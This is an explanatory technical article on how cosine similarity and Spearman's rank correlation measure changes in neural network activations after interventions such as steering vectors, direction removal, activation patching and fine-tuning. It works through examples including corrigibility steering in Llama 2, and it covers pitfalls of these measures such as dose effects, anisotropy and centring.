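# Cosine similarity and rank correlation as measures of how interventions change neural network representations

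## What is compared when a network is intervened on

Researchers use cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation to describe how much a neural network's internal activity changes when they deliberately alter the network. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, or lists of numbers, and ignores their magnitudes. Spearman's rank correlation, also called Spearman's rho, compares the order in which two lists rank the same items. Both range from -1 to 1, where 1 means full agreement. Statisticians used both measures long before they were applied to neural networks. They became common in work on neural networks with interpretability research, which studies what a network computes by looking at its internals, and with methods that control a language model by editing its internals while it runs.

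### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The list a network holds at one layer and one position, for one input, is an activation vector. Position matters because language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. The activation vectors for a set of inputs, stacked as the rows of a table, make up a representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines representations this way.

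Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does something slightly unusual: it adds its output to the vector it received and passes on the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token before any processing. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, write the vector that leaves the last layer, L, as a sum:

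h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L-1))

h_0 is the embedding, and f_1(h_0) is what the first layer adds after processing h_0. The model uses h_L to compute a score for every possible next token.

Suppose the stream has only three numbers and starts at (1, 0, 2). Layer 1 adds (0, 1, 0), which makes (1, 1, 2). Layer 2 adds (1, 0, -1), which makes (2, 1, 1). Now suppose a researcher adds (0, 0, 3) between the two layers, so layer 2 receives (1, 1, 5) instead of (1, 1, 2). Layer 2 computes its addition from what it receives, so it may now add something quite different. If it still added (1, 0, -1), the stream would end at (2, 1, 4). An edit to the stream therefore stays in the sum, unless a later layer cancels it, and also changes what later layers add.

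Real streams have far more than three coordinates. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

### A steering vector in a model that answers multiple-choice questions

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, weights, layers or input, made to see its effect. One of the simplest is to add a fixed vector to the residual stream. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. They wanted to make the model show more or less of behaviours such as corrigibility, the willingness to let people change or correct it. They tested corrigibility with two-option questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it talk in slang,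 with (A) for yes and (B) for no.

To build the steering vector, the researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the corrigible answer appended and once with the other letter. They recorded the activation vector at the letter in both runs, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged the differences over all the questions. Because the two runs differ only in the letter, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour should cancel. On new questions, they added the steering vector to the stream at every position after the prompt, multiplied by 1 to push the model towards the behaviour or by -1 to push it away.

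They tried every layer and scored the results on 50 questions held out from the averaging. Layer 13 and its neighbours gave the largest effects. They also steered a larger version of the model, Llama 2 13B Chat, at layer 13. Its average probability of giving the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and 0.45 with a multiplier of -1.

There are two reasons to expect a middle layer to work best. First, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations begin to separate by behaviour, not just by answer letter, about a third of the way through the network, so a vector taken much earlier would capture little of that difference. Second, the layers after the insertion have to turn the change into a different answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this as a reason for steering at layer 40 of a larger model, where half the network still lies ahead. In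 the Llama experiment, the remaining part consists of layers 14 to 32 and the final step from activations to token scores. Its weights stay fixed, so it is a frozen readout, and the steering vector affects the answer only through it.

The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the activation it is added to, so the same multiplier can produce different doses. A vector of length 5 is a dose of 0.1 when added to an activation of length 50, and 0.05 when added to one of length 100. Panickssery and colleagues point out that activations generally grow longer from layer to layer. They kept the multiplier constant in their search over layers, and concede that this could have skewed their choice of the best layer. Published steering experiments also differ in where they add the vector. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which uses the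 same kind of two-option question, adds it only at the last token.

### Four other interventions

To remove a direction, a researcher measures how far each activation vector extends along it and subtracts that component. For example, removing the direction of the first coordinate from (2, 1, 1) leaves (0, 1, 1). Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas the amount that removal subtracts depends on the activation, and an activation with no component along the direction is unchanged.

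In activation patching, the inserted vector comes from another input. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) runs a model on one text and stores its activation vectors, then runs it on a second text, replaces the vectors at one layer with the stored ones, and lets the later layers continue. If the model's next token then fits the first text, the patched activations carried the information that determined it.

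Deleting a layer drops one term from the sum above. The stream passes through unchanged at that point, and every later layer computes its addition from a stream without that term.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it changes the weights themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) feeds the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one activation vector from the other at the middle layer. The average difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, worked as a steering vector. When the researchers added it to the fine-tuned model, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning and steering therefore overlap more than their names suggest, but they differ in a way that matters for measurement. After steering at layer 13, the later layers process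 activations as before. After fine-tuning, layers 14 to 32 may have changed as well, so an unchanged activation vector at layer 13 can still lead to a new answer.

### Three comparisons under one name

Papers use "representational similarity" for at least three comparisons, and a score from one of them cannot stand in for a score from another.

Researchers run the same input with and without the intervention and compare the resulting activations, usually by cosine similarity. In the Llama experiment, a researcher would run each question with and without the steering vector, take the two activation vectors at (say) layer 20 and the last token, and compute the cosine similarity between them. The average over the 50 questions is the score for that layer. At layer 13, where the researcher adds the steering vector, the score follows arithmetically from the original activation and the added vector.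 The score depends on how the network responded only from layer 14 on. Researchers can also compare the network's final outputs. *StateSwap* (2026), which intervenes on models answering multiple-choice questions, computes cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the token scores with and without the intervention, and reports it next to a measure of how far the output probabilities moved.

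Other studies compare two directions, such as the steering vectors for corrigibility and refusal. The usual metric is still cosine similarity, but it does not compare activations before and after an intervention, and the score describes no particular input. Panickssery and colleagues used it to compare steering vectors from the chat model with those from the base model, which had not yet been trained on dialogue. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) computes the cosine similarity between every pair of five personality directions and alters the pairs that score above 0.5 so that they no longer overlap. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the activation difference from each pair of answers with the steering vector obtained by averaging those differences, to see how well the pairs agree. All of these comparisons concern the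 tools of an intervention. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues use "representational similarity" only for comparisons between activations of the same set of inputs, which excludes a cosine between two steering vectors.

The third comparison looks at how a whole set of inputs lie relative to one another. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs and enters it in a table, the dissimilarity matrix, then makes a second table after the intervention and correlates the two. This is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists also use to compare computer models with brain recordings. Only the entries on one side of the diagonal go into the correlation, so that each pair counts once and the distance from an input to itself is left out. For n inputs that leaves n(n - 1)/2 numbers, or 1,225 for the 50 test questions.

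Spearman's rho is the usual correlation for this purpose. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a first language in speech models later trained on another, computes cosine similarities between 500 speech samples (124,750 pairs) and compares the tables of two models with Spearman's rho. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) carries out the same analysis before and after fine-tuning, but with the Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves rather than their ranks. In both papers, cosine similarity supplies the entries of the tables, so a methods section that mentions both "cosine" and "Spearman" may be describing two steps of one measurement.

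The Llama experiment shows why it is worth distinguishing these comparisons. With a fixed multiplier, steering at layer 13 adds the same vector to every question's activation at a given position. Comparing the same input before and after steering will therefore normally show a change. But a table of the straight-line distances between different questions' activations would stay the same, because the added vector cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

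### Why researchers want a single number

For one question and one token position, Llama 2 7B Chat produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activation values across its layers. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours with two multipliers at every layer, which gives 448 steered versions of the model. Nobody can inspect all these activations coordinate by coordinate on 50 questions per version, but one score per layer can be plotted as a curve.

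Such scores are also easy to compute. They require a run of the network with the intervention, a run without it, and some arithmetic, with no further training. They need no labels, so they can be computed even on inputs that have no right answer. This is why *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* could use random web text. Judging behaviour usually takes more work. For open-ended answers, Panickssery and colleagues had to use a second language model, GPT-4, to grade how much of the behaviour each answer showed, and then check a sample of the grades by hand.

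### What accuracy records

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly according to an answer key. A model that gets 31 of 50 questions right has an accuracy of 62%. Each corrigibility question has an answer that shows the behaviour but no correct answer in this sense, so researchers use a separate test to check whether steering damages a model's knowledge. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

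Panickssery and colleagues ran a reduced version of MMLU on the steered 13B model and reported the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. This average can change only slightly when accuracy changes a lot. If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.55 on each of ten questions, its accuracy is 100%. If steering lowers each of those probabilities to 0.45, the average falls by only 0.10, but accuracy falls to zero. Later papers report accuracy itself. *TopoSteer* (2026) steers five models towards conscientiousness and reports MMLU changes between a loss of 1.66 points and a gain of 0.44. Losses can be larger. One of the methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) lost 16 points when used to steer for honesty, though it largely preserved the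 model's abilities when used to steer for compassion.

Accuracy measures a network's outputs against an external standard, whereas cosine similarity and Spearman's rho compare the network only with itself, before and after the intervention. Both similarity measures are symmetric, so swapping "before" and "after" leaves the score unchanged. An intervention that raises accuracy by five points has the same similarity scores as the one that undoes it, so even a low score does not indicate whether an intervention improved or harmed the network.

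Accuracy also depends on how the rest of the network uses an activation. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a neural response carries information about some feature of the world and whether it is functional, meaning that later processes use it. They give the example of a brain area where activity merely spills over from elsewhere. A recording there would carry the information, even though the area plays no part in the behaviour. Similarly, a steering vector can change coordinates that the frozen readout hardly depends on for a given question, and accuracy does not measure those changes. Accuracy also does not show where a change happened. A 16-point drop could begin at the layer where the researcher added the vector or ten layers later, and finding out which requires examining the activations.

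## What cosine similarity measures before and after an intervention

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The inner product x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the length ‖x‖ is the square root of x · x. In the three-number example above, the stream ended at (2, 1, 1) without the intervention and, if layer 2 still made the same addition, at (2, 1, 4) with it. The inner product is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and the lengths are √6 and √21, so the cosine similarity is 9/(√6 × √21) ≈ 0.80.

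This number is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Some papers report the angle itself, here 37 degrees, as the angular distance. Others report one minus the cosine, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. All three measures put pairs of vectors in the same order of closeness, but their scales differ. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that one minus the cosine is about half the square of the angle (in radians) when the angle is small. Doubling a small angle therefore roughly quadruples one minus the cosine, from 0.005 at 5.7 degrees to 0.02 at 11.4 degrees. The 5.7-degree angle has a cosine of 0.995, which is easy to mistake for no change.

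Averaging cosines gives a different result from averaging angles. If an intervention leaves one activation unchanged and rotates another by 60 degrees, the average angle is 30 degrees, but the average cosine is 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

### What the score keeps and discards

Cosine similarity has a fixed range, so a researcher can plot all layers of a network on one axis. It does not depend on vector length, which helps because activations grow from layer to layer. It also stays the same when both vectors rotate together, since rotation preserves lengths and inner products. This matters because the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. One could rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match, and the network would compute the same outputs, apart from some details of how layers normalise their input.

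Stretching individual coordinates changes the cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of each by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, -1), whose cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that training leaves such stretching factors undetermined in some recommender models, which makes the cosines between their learned vectors arbitrary. Bouhsine replies that the problem disappears if the vectors are held at length 1 during training, but concedes that rescaling them afterwards does not fix it. Language models do not normally hold the residual stream at length 1, so rescaling their vectors afterwards would not fix the problem either. The problem is milder when comparing vectors from one layer before and after an intervention, because both use the same scales. But scales can differ between layers, so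 a cosine of 0.9 at layer 10 may not represent the same amount of change as 0.9 at layer 20.

Because cosine similarity ignores length, an intervention can have a perfect score where the researcher makes it and still change the direction of later activations. For example, doubling an activation from (1, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 4) gives a score of exactly 1. In most current transformers, each layer first rescales the vector it receives to a standard length, so layer 2 would still add (1, 0, -1), but to a stream twice as long. The stream then ends at (3, 2, 3) instead of (2, 1, 1), and the cosine similarity between those two is 0.96.

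### The score at the point of intervention

Suppose a researcher adds a vector s to an activation x, at right angles to it and with r times its length, so that r is the dose. Because x · s is 0, the inner product of x with x + s is just ‖x‖². By Pythagoras, the length of x + s is ‖x‖√(1 + r²). Dividing gives

cos(x, x + s) = 1/√(1 + r²)

| Dose r | Cosine similarity | One minus cosine | Angle | Length after / before |
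|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.106 | 26.6° | 1.118 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 45.0° | 1.414 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 63.4° | 2.236 |

If s is at right angles to the activation, the cosine depends only on the relative length of s. A steering vector for corrigibility, one for refusal and a random vector therefore all give the same cosine at the same relative length, as do s and -s. In the Llama experiment, multipliers of 1 and -1 had opposite effects on the answers, but the before-and-after cosine at the layer of insertion would have been nearly the same for both.

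If s has cosine c with x, the score is (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²). At a dose of r = 0.5, the score is 0.92 for c = 0.3, 0.89 for c = 0 (right angles), and 0.87 for c = -0.3. The score therefore depends on the angle between the vector and the activation, but not on what later layers do with the vector.

Removing a direction works similarly. Let x have length 1 and cosine c with the direction. The component along the direction has length c, and by Pythagoras what remains has length √(1 - c²). The inner product of x with the remainder is 1 - c², and dividing by the two lengths leaves

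cos(x, x after removal) = √(1 - c²)

In the earlier example, where removal turned (2, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 1), c is 2/√6 = 0.82 and the cosine similarity is 0.58. Directions of interest usually make up much less of an activation. With c = 0.1, complete removal gives 0.995, the same score as adding a vector at a dose of 0.1. The scores match even though removal leaves none of the direction for later layers to use, while the addition only shifts the activation slightly.

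The scores for two of the other interventions can also be computed without running the altered network. For activation patching, the score is the cosine between the stored activation and the one it replaces. For deleting a layer, it is the cosine between the layer's input and output in the original network. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) describes how researchers use one minus this cosine, averaged over tokens and texts, to choose which layers to prune. This takes little compute because one ordinary run of the network gives the scores for every layer. But because the altered network is never run, the scores cannot reflect how later layers may amplify a small change.

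Steering strength affects behaviour. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two of Google's Gemma models at 14 strengths and had another language model grade the answers. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers follow the instructions less well. Cosine similarity, measured where the steering vector is added to the representation, is a fair measure of steering strength, but a researcher who knows both vectors can calculate it before intervening.

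### Why one multiplier gives many scores

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors it compares, but the length of the original activation still affects the score, because a fixed steering vector is a larger dose for a shorter activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much activation lengths vary at a layer three quarters of the way through seven language models. For the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. A steering vector that is a dose of 0.5 for an activation of average length is a dose of 1 for an activation half that length, and the score drops from 0.894 to 0.707.

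The variation can be far greater within a prompt. The first token in the Llama and Qwen models can have an exceptionally long activation vector, so adding the same vector barely changes its direction. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the standard deviation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 8% to 140% of the mean. An average score over all tokens therefore combines interventions of very different relative strengths.

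Their paper also contains a formula for setting the dose token by token. To bring an activation from cosine c with the steering direction to a target cosine g, the dose has to be

r = g√(1 - c²)/√(1 - g²) - c

An activation that starts at right angles to the direction needs a dose of 0.58 to reach a target cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, while one that starts at c = 0.2 needs only 0.37. Both activations end at the same cosine similarity with the direction, but they turn by different angles to get there, so the cosine similarity between the original and edited versions still differs from one activation to the other.

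### What changes at later layers

In layers after the intervention, cosine similarity reflects the network's response, but it can also change when a layer doesn't respond to the intervention and adds the same vector in both runs. In the three-number example, the intervention turned (1, 1, 2) into (1, 1, 5), which gives a cosine of 0.94. Layer 2 then added (1, 0, -1) in both runs, and the cosine fell to 0.80. If it had added (2, 2, 2) in both runs instead, the cosine would have risen to 0.96.

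A misleading rise in cosine similarity is more common than a misleading fall, because the residual stream tends to grow over the layers. Adding a steering vector of length 25 at right angles to an activation of length 50 gives a cosine similarity of 0.894 between the original and steered activations. Suppose later layers add the same outputs as they would without steering, the unsteered activation grows to length 100, and the steering vector stays at right angles to it. The steering vector's length falls from a half to a quarter of the activation's, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.970. Cosine similarity can therefore climb back towards 1 over the later layers whether the network is correcting the disturbance or not responding to it at all.

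To separate the steering vector's direct effect from the response of later layers, researchers can take a later layer's activation from the run without steering, add the steering vector to it, and compute the cosine between the activation before and after the addition. This is the score the layer would have if no layer in between had responded to the steering. If the measured score differs, the layers in between have changed what they add. Researchers need a matched random intervention to tell whether those layers respond to the meaning of the vector or would respond the same way to any vector of that length.

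### Angle and length in steering experiments

Measuring only the angle makes sense if a network stores what matters in the direction of its activations. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by using linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling every activation to length 1 changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. This held even for Gemma, whose activation lengths vary most. For these concepts, at least, cosine similarity discards little information that a linear classifier could use.

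Length may still affect what the model does. In a second experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation towards the concept direction until its cosine with that direction reached a target value, then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. All four versions have the same cosine with the original activation. They measured how well the steering worked and the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token.

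| Target cosine with the concept | Perplexity relative to no steering, original length | Same, length × 1.2 | Task gain in points, original length | Same, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra length nearly halves the perplexity, so two interventions with identical cosine scores can damage the model's predictions by very different amounts. But the effect is large only where steering has already ruined those predictions. At a target of 0.3, where the output might still be useful, length makes almost no difference.

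Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room, so a strong concept crowds out other information. The arithmetic fits this. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to a cosine similarity of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the rest of its content to √(1 - 0.49) = 0.71 of its original size. Multiplying the length by 1.2 brings this back up to 0.86. However, length made little difference in another of their comparisons. Adding a steering vector had almost the same effect at all strengths whether or not the activation was then returned to its original length. The researchers think that how evenly a method steers different tokens also matters.

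A third experiment gives the most direct evidence that interventions with equal cosine scores can have different effects. The researchers kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept fixed, and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), either towards a random direction or towards one along which activations vary a lot. The before-and-after cosine is the same either way. Random turns raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, and turns towards high-variance directions raised it by 32% to 43%. Each of these percentages is an average over only two combinations of model and dataset, so the sizes are rough.

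### How similar two directions are by chance

A cosine of 0.1 between a representation before and after an intervention would mean a drastic change, but 0.1 between two independently built steering vectors may be a sign that they have something in common. Two random high-dimensional vectors are "almost always almost orthogonal", in the words of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). If the axes are rotated so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so for a random direction each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

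Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 2 7B Chat, have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.108, for cosines between text vectors with 768 coordinates. Fewer than 0.3% of random pairs exceed it. At 4,096 coordinates the same rule gives 0.047, and a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. The relation is still weak, because projecting one vector onto the other recovers only 0.1² = 1% of its squared length.

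The rule requires vectors with no preferred direction. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives it for vectors with independent coordinates that average zero, and notes that it applies "once dominant mean effects are removed". Real activations share directions (anisotropy), so the cosine similarity between unrelated activations can be far above 0.016. Even after subtracting the mean, activations that varied equally along only 100 directions would have cosine similarities with a spread of 0.1, however many coordinates the vectors have.

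### Averaging and the cosine

Most steering vectors are averages. For instance, the difference-in-means method in AxBench uses 144 examples in total and subtracts the average activation over texts that do not express a concept from the average over texts that do. Averages resemble one another much more than the individual vectors do.

Suppose 2n vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, and a researcher splits them into two sets of n. The inner product of the two sums has n² terms of size c. The squared length of one sum has n terms equal to 1, for each vector with itself, and n(n - 1) terms equal to c. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), which measures how close groups of documents are, uses the same expansion to get average cosines from sums without going through every pair. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the cosine between the two means:

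cos(mean 1, mean 2) = nc/(1 + (n - 1)c)

| Cosine between single vectors | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

With c = 0.1, any two examples are 84 degrees apart, yet the means of two sets of 50 examples have a cosine of 0.85. Averaging keeps the part that all the vectors share and shrinks the rest. Statisticians have known the formula since 1910 as the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of repeated measurements. *Measured or Real?* (2026) explains that averaging K measurements divides the variance of the noise by K. A cosine of 0.85 between two such means therefore shows that 50 examples are enough to estimate the average direction fairly well, but not that individual examples point close to it.

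Braun compares each activation difference with the average of these differences. Under the same assumptions, the expected cosine similarity is √((1 + (n - 1)c)/n), or 0.34 for c = 0.1 and n = 50. The same dataset can thus yield 0.10, 0.34 or 0.85, depending on whether a researcher compares examples with each other, examples with their mean, or one mean with another.

When the two sets come from different behaviours, the vectors may have cosine w within a set but a lower cosine b across sets. The formula becomes nb/(1 + (n - 1)w), which approaches b/w as n grows. With w = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the means of two 50-example sets have a cosine of 0.42, and the limit is 0.5. The limit is more useful for judging whether corrigibility and refusal share a direction, because it does not depend on how many examples the researcher collected.

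The component that vectors share may also have little to do with the behaviour. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and averaged each cluster. The averages had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.36 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and 0.30 in DinoV2, a vision model. Subtracting the overall mean brought both figures within 0.002 of zero. Difference-in-means cancels such a common offset, but it can introduce another. In AxBench, all concepts use the same negative examples, so every steering vector contains the same subtracted average. For example, if two concepts have averages (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the negative examples have average (0, 0, 1), all three averages are at right angles to one another. Subtracting the third from each of the other two gives (1, 0, -1) and (0, 1, -1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

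Two halves of one dataset can agree on a direction that would change with new data. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a study of gene editing, randomly split the cells that had received each edit into halves 50 times and computed the cosine between the two halves' average shifts. The study treats the result as a check on sampling precision, not as evidence that a new experiment would find the same shift. The two halves of a set of contrast pairs likewise share a question format and a source, so the steering vectors computed from them may agree and still change when a researcher writes new questions.

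The order of averaging also matters for before-and-after scores. Hinostroza and colleagues compute a cosine for each token and then average the cosines. One can instead average the activations first and compute the cosine between the two means, which can give a higher or lower score. If two activations both start at (1, 0) and an intervention moves them to (1, 1) and (1, -1), each cosine is 0.71, but the changes cancel in the mean, so the cosine between the means is 1. If an intervention adds (1, 0) to the activations (10, 1) and (-10, 1), each cosine is above 0.999, but the mean moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the cosine between the means is 0.71.

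## Why cosine similarity can be high or low for unrelated reasons

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. If all of a network's activations lie far from the origin on the same side, the angles between them are small whatever the inputs are. If one coordinate is far larger than the others, it almost entirely determines the angle. Stretching some coordinates also changes the angle, and in some models this can happen without changing any predictions. These effects can raise or lower the similarity between activations before and after an intervention for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

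### A shared offset

Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector m, with squared length 99, and an individual part with squared length 1 that differs from input to input. If the individual parts are at right angles to m, each activation has a squared length of 100. For two inputs with individual parts u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(m + u, m + v) = (99 + u · v)/100 = 0.99 + 0.01 cos(u, v)

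The representations of two unrelated inputs can have a cosine of 0.99 if they share a large component, even when their individual parts are at right angles. If an intervention then replaces one input's individual part with an unrelated one of the same size, the cosine between its representations before and after is also 0.99, even though everything that distinguished the input from others is gone.

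| Change to the individual part | Cosine similarity | Cosine after subtracting m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Replaced by an unrelated one | 0.990 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | 0.980 | -1.0 |

Cosine similarity here ranges only from 0.98 for opposite to 1 for identical, so a researcher who sees 0.99 and concludes that the intervention left the representation nearly intact would be badly wrong.

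Real activations can be at least this extreme. Researchers usually measure this sharing of directions, called anisotropy, as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen inputs. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) computed this average for 19 encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector. It was 0.996 for GPT-2, 0.954 for RoBERTa, 0.572 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.466 for Mistral-7B, and 0.016 for all-mpnet-base, which was trained specifically to compare sentences. So if an intervention on GPT-2 gave a before-and-after cosine of 0.996 for these vectors, the edited vector would be no closer to the original than a random other sentence's vector is on average. The same cosine in all-mpnet-base would mean that the vector had barely changed.

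However, the average cosine similarity between random pairs mainly reflects how far the data's mean is from the origin. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) points out that this average approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is at the origin, no matter how unevenly the data spread. It is therefore a poor measure of isotropy in the statistical sense, which requires data to vary equally in all directions around their mean, with no correlation between coordinates, wherever that mean lies.

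### What centring deletes

The obvious fix is to estimate m by averaging the activations over many inputs, then subtract it before computing the cosine. This centring gives the right-hand column of the table. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies measures by the changes of coordinates that leave them unaffected. Plain cosine is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but it changes if the same vector is added to every activation. Cosine after centring can be unaffected by that addition too. Centring can therefore hide the effect of steering, which adds the same vector to every activation.

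Suppose a steering vector s of length 5 is added to the activations above, which have length 10, and s is at right angles to m and to all the individual parts. The dose is 0.5, and the plain cosine between the original and steered activations is 0.89. Subtracting the unsteered mean from both versions leaves u and u + s. Since s is five times as long as u, their cosine is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Subtracting each condition's own mean leaves u in both, because the steered mean is m + s, so the cosine is exactly 1.

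It is easy to produce the score of 1 by accident, for instance by centring each table of activations separately. The score correctly reflects that the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another, but it would stay at 1 under a uniform shift of any size. In layers after the insertion, the response usually varies from input to input, so the score would not be exactly 1. Separate centring would still remove the average response, which is usually the effect the researcher wanted to produce.

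Using the unsteered mean for both conditions avoids this, though 0.20 is not the "true" similarity either, because it depends on the size of the steering vector relative to the differences between inputs. Later layers also receive the offset, and nothing in the network subtracts it. Many older transformers do subtract a mean before each layer, in a step called LayerNorm, but this is the average of one vector's own coordinates, such as 4 for (10, 1, 1), not an average over inputs. The Pearson correlation over coordinates is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average. In Parupudi's comparison of metrics, it ranked pairs of sentences almost identically to ordinary cosine with every encoder, which shows that this subtraction does little to reduce anisotropy.

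Centring can also mislead when a researcher compares two class means, such as the average activations for corrigible and non-corrigible answers. If the researcher subtracts the overall average of the two classes from each mean, the cosine between the results is always -1, because the overall average lies on the line between the two means. For example, with equally large classes and means of (10, 1) and (10, 0.8), the overall average is (10, 0.9), and the centred means are (0, 0.1) and (0, -0.1). The cosine is also -1 when the classes differ in size. A researcher who did not know this might report that the network represents the two kinds of answer as opposites. With k classes whose means are all equally far apart, centring forces the cosine between any two of them to be -1/(k - 1), for instance -0.5 for three classes, so the effect is largest when there are few classes.

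An average over separate reference texts avoids the forced result, but the choice of texts matters. Subtracting an average over the 50 corrigibility questions removes whatever those questions have in common, such as the two-option format, while subtracting an average over general web text leaves the format in the comparison. Neither choice is wrong, but they give different scores, so a paper has to state which texts supplied the mean. The researcher also cannot check the choice by confirming that unrelated inputs now have an average cosine near zero. By Rudman and Eickhoff's argument, centring guarantees this result for the texts that supplied the mean, even if the data vary along only one direction.

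### Dominant coordinates

Centring does not help when one coordinate varies much more than the rest, because that coordinate can still dominate the cosine. Suppose a set of activations has a mean of zero and includes (10, 1, 2), (10, -2, 1) and (-10, 1, 2). The first two have the same first coordinate, so their cosine is 100/105 = 0.95, even though their last two coordinates are at right angles. The first and third have first coordinates of opposite sign, so their cosine is -95/105 = -0.90, even though their last two coordinates are identical.

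Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates dominated cosine similarity in four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they deleted the largest contributor in layer 11 of BERT and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, so which tokens counted as similar had changed almost completely. The same deletion in Word2vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, left 99.8% of the variance explained.

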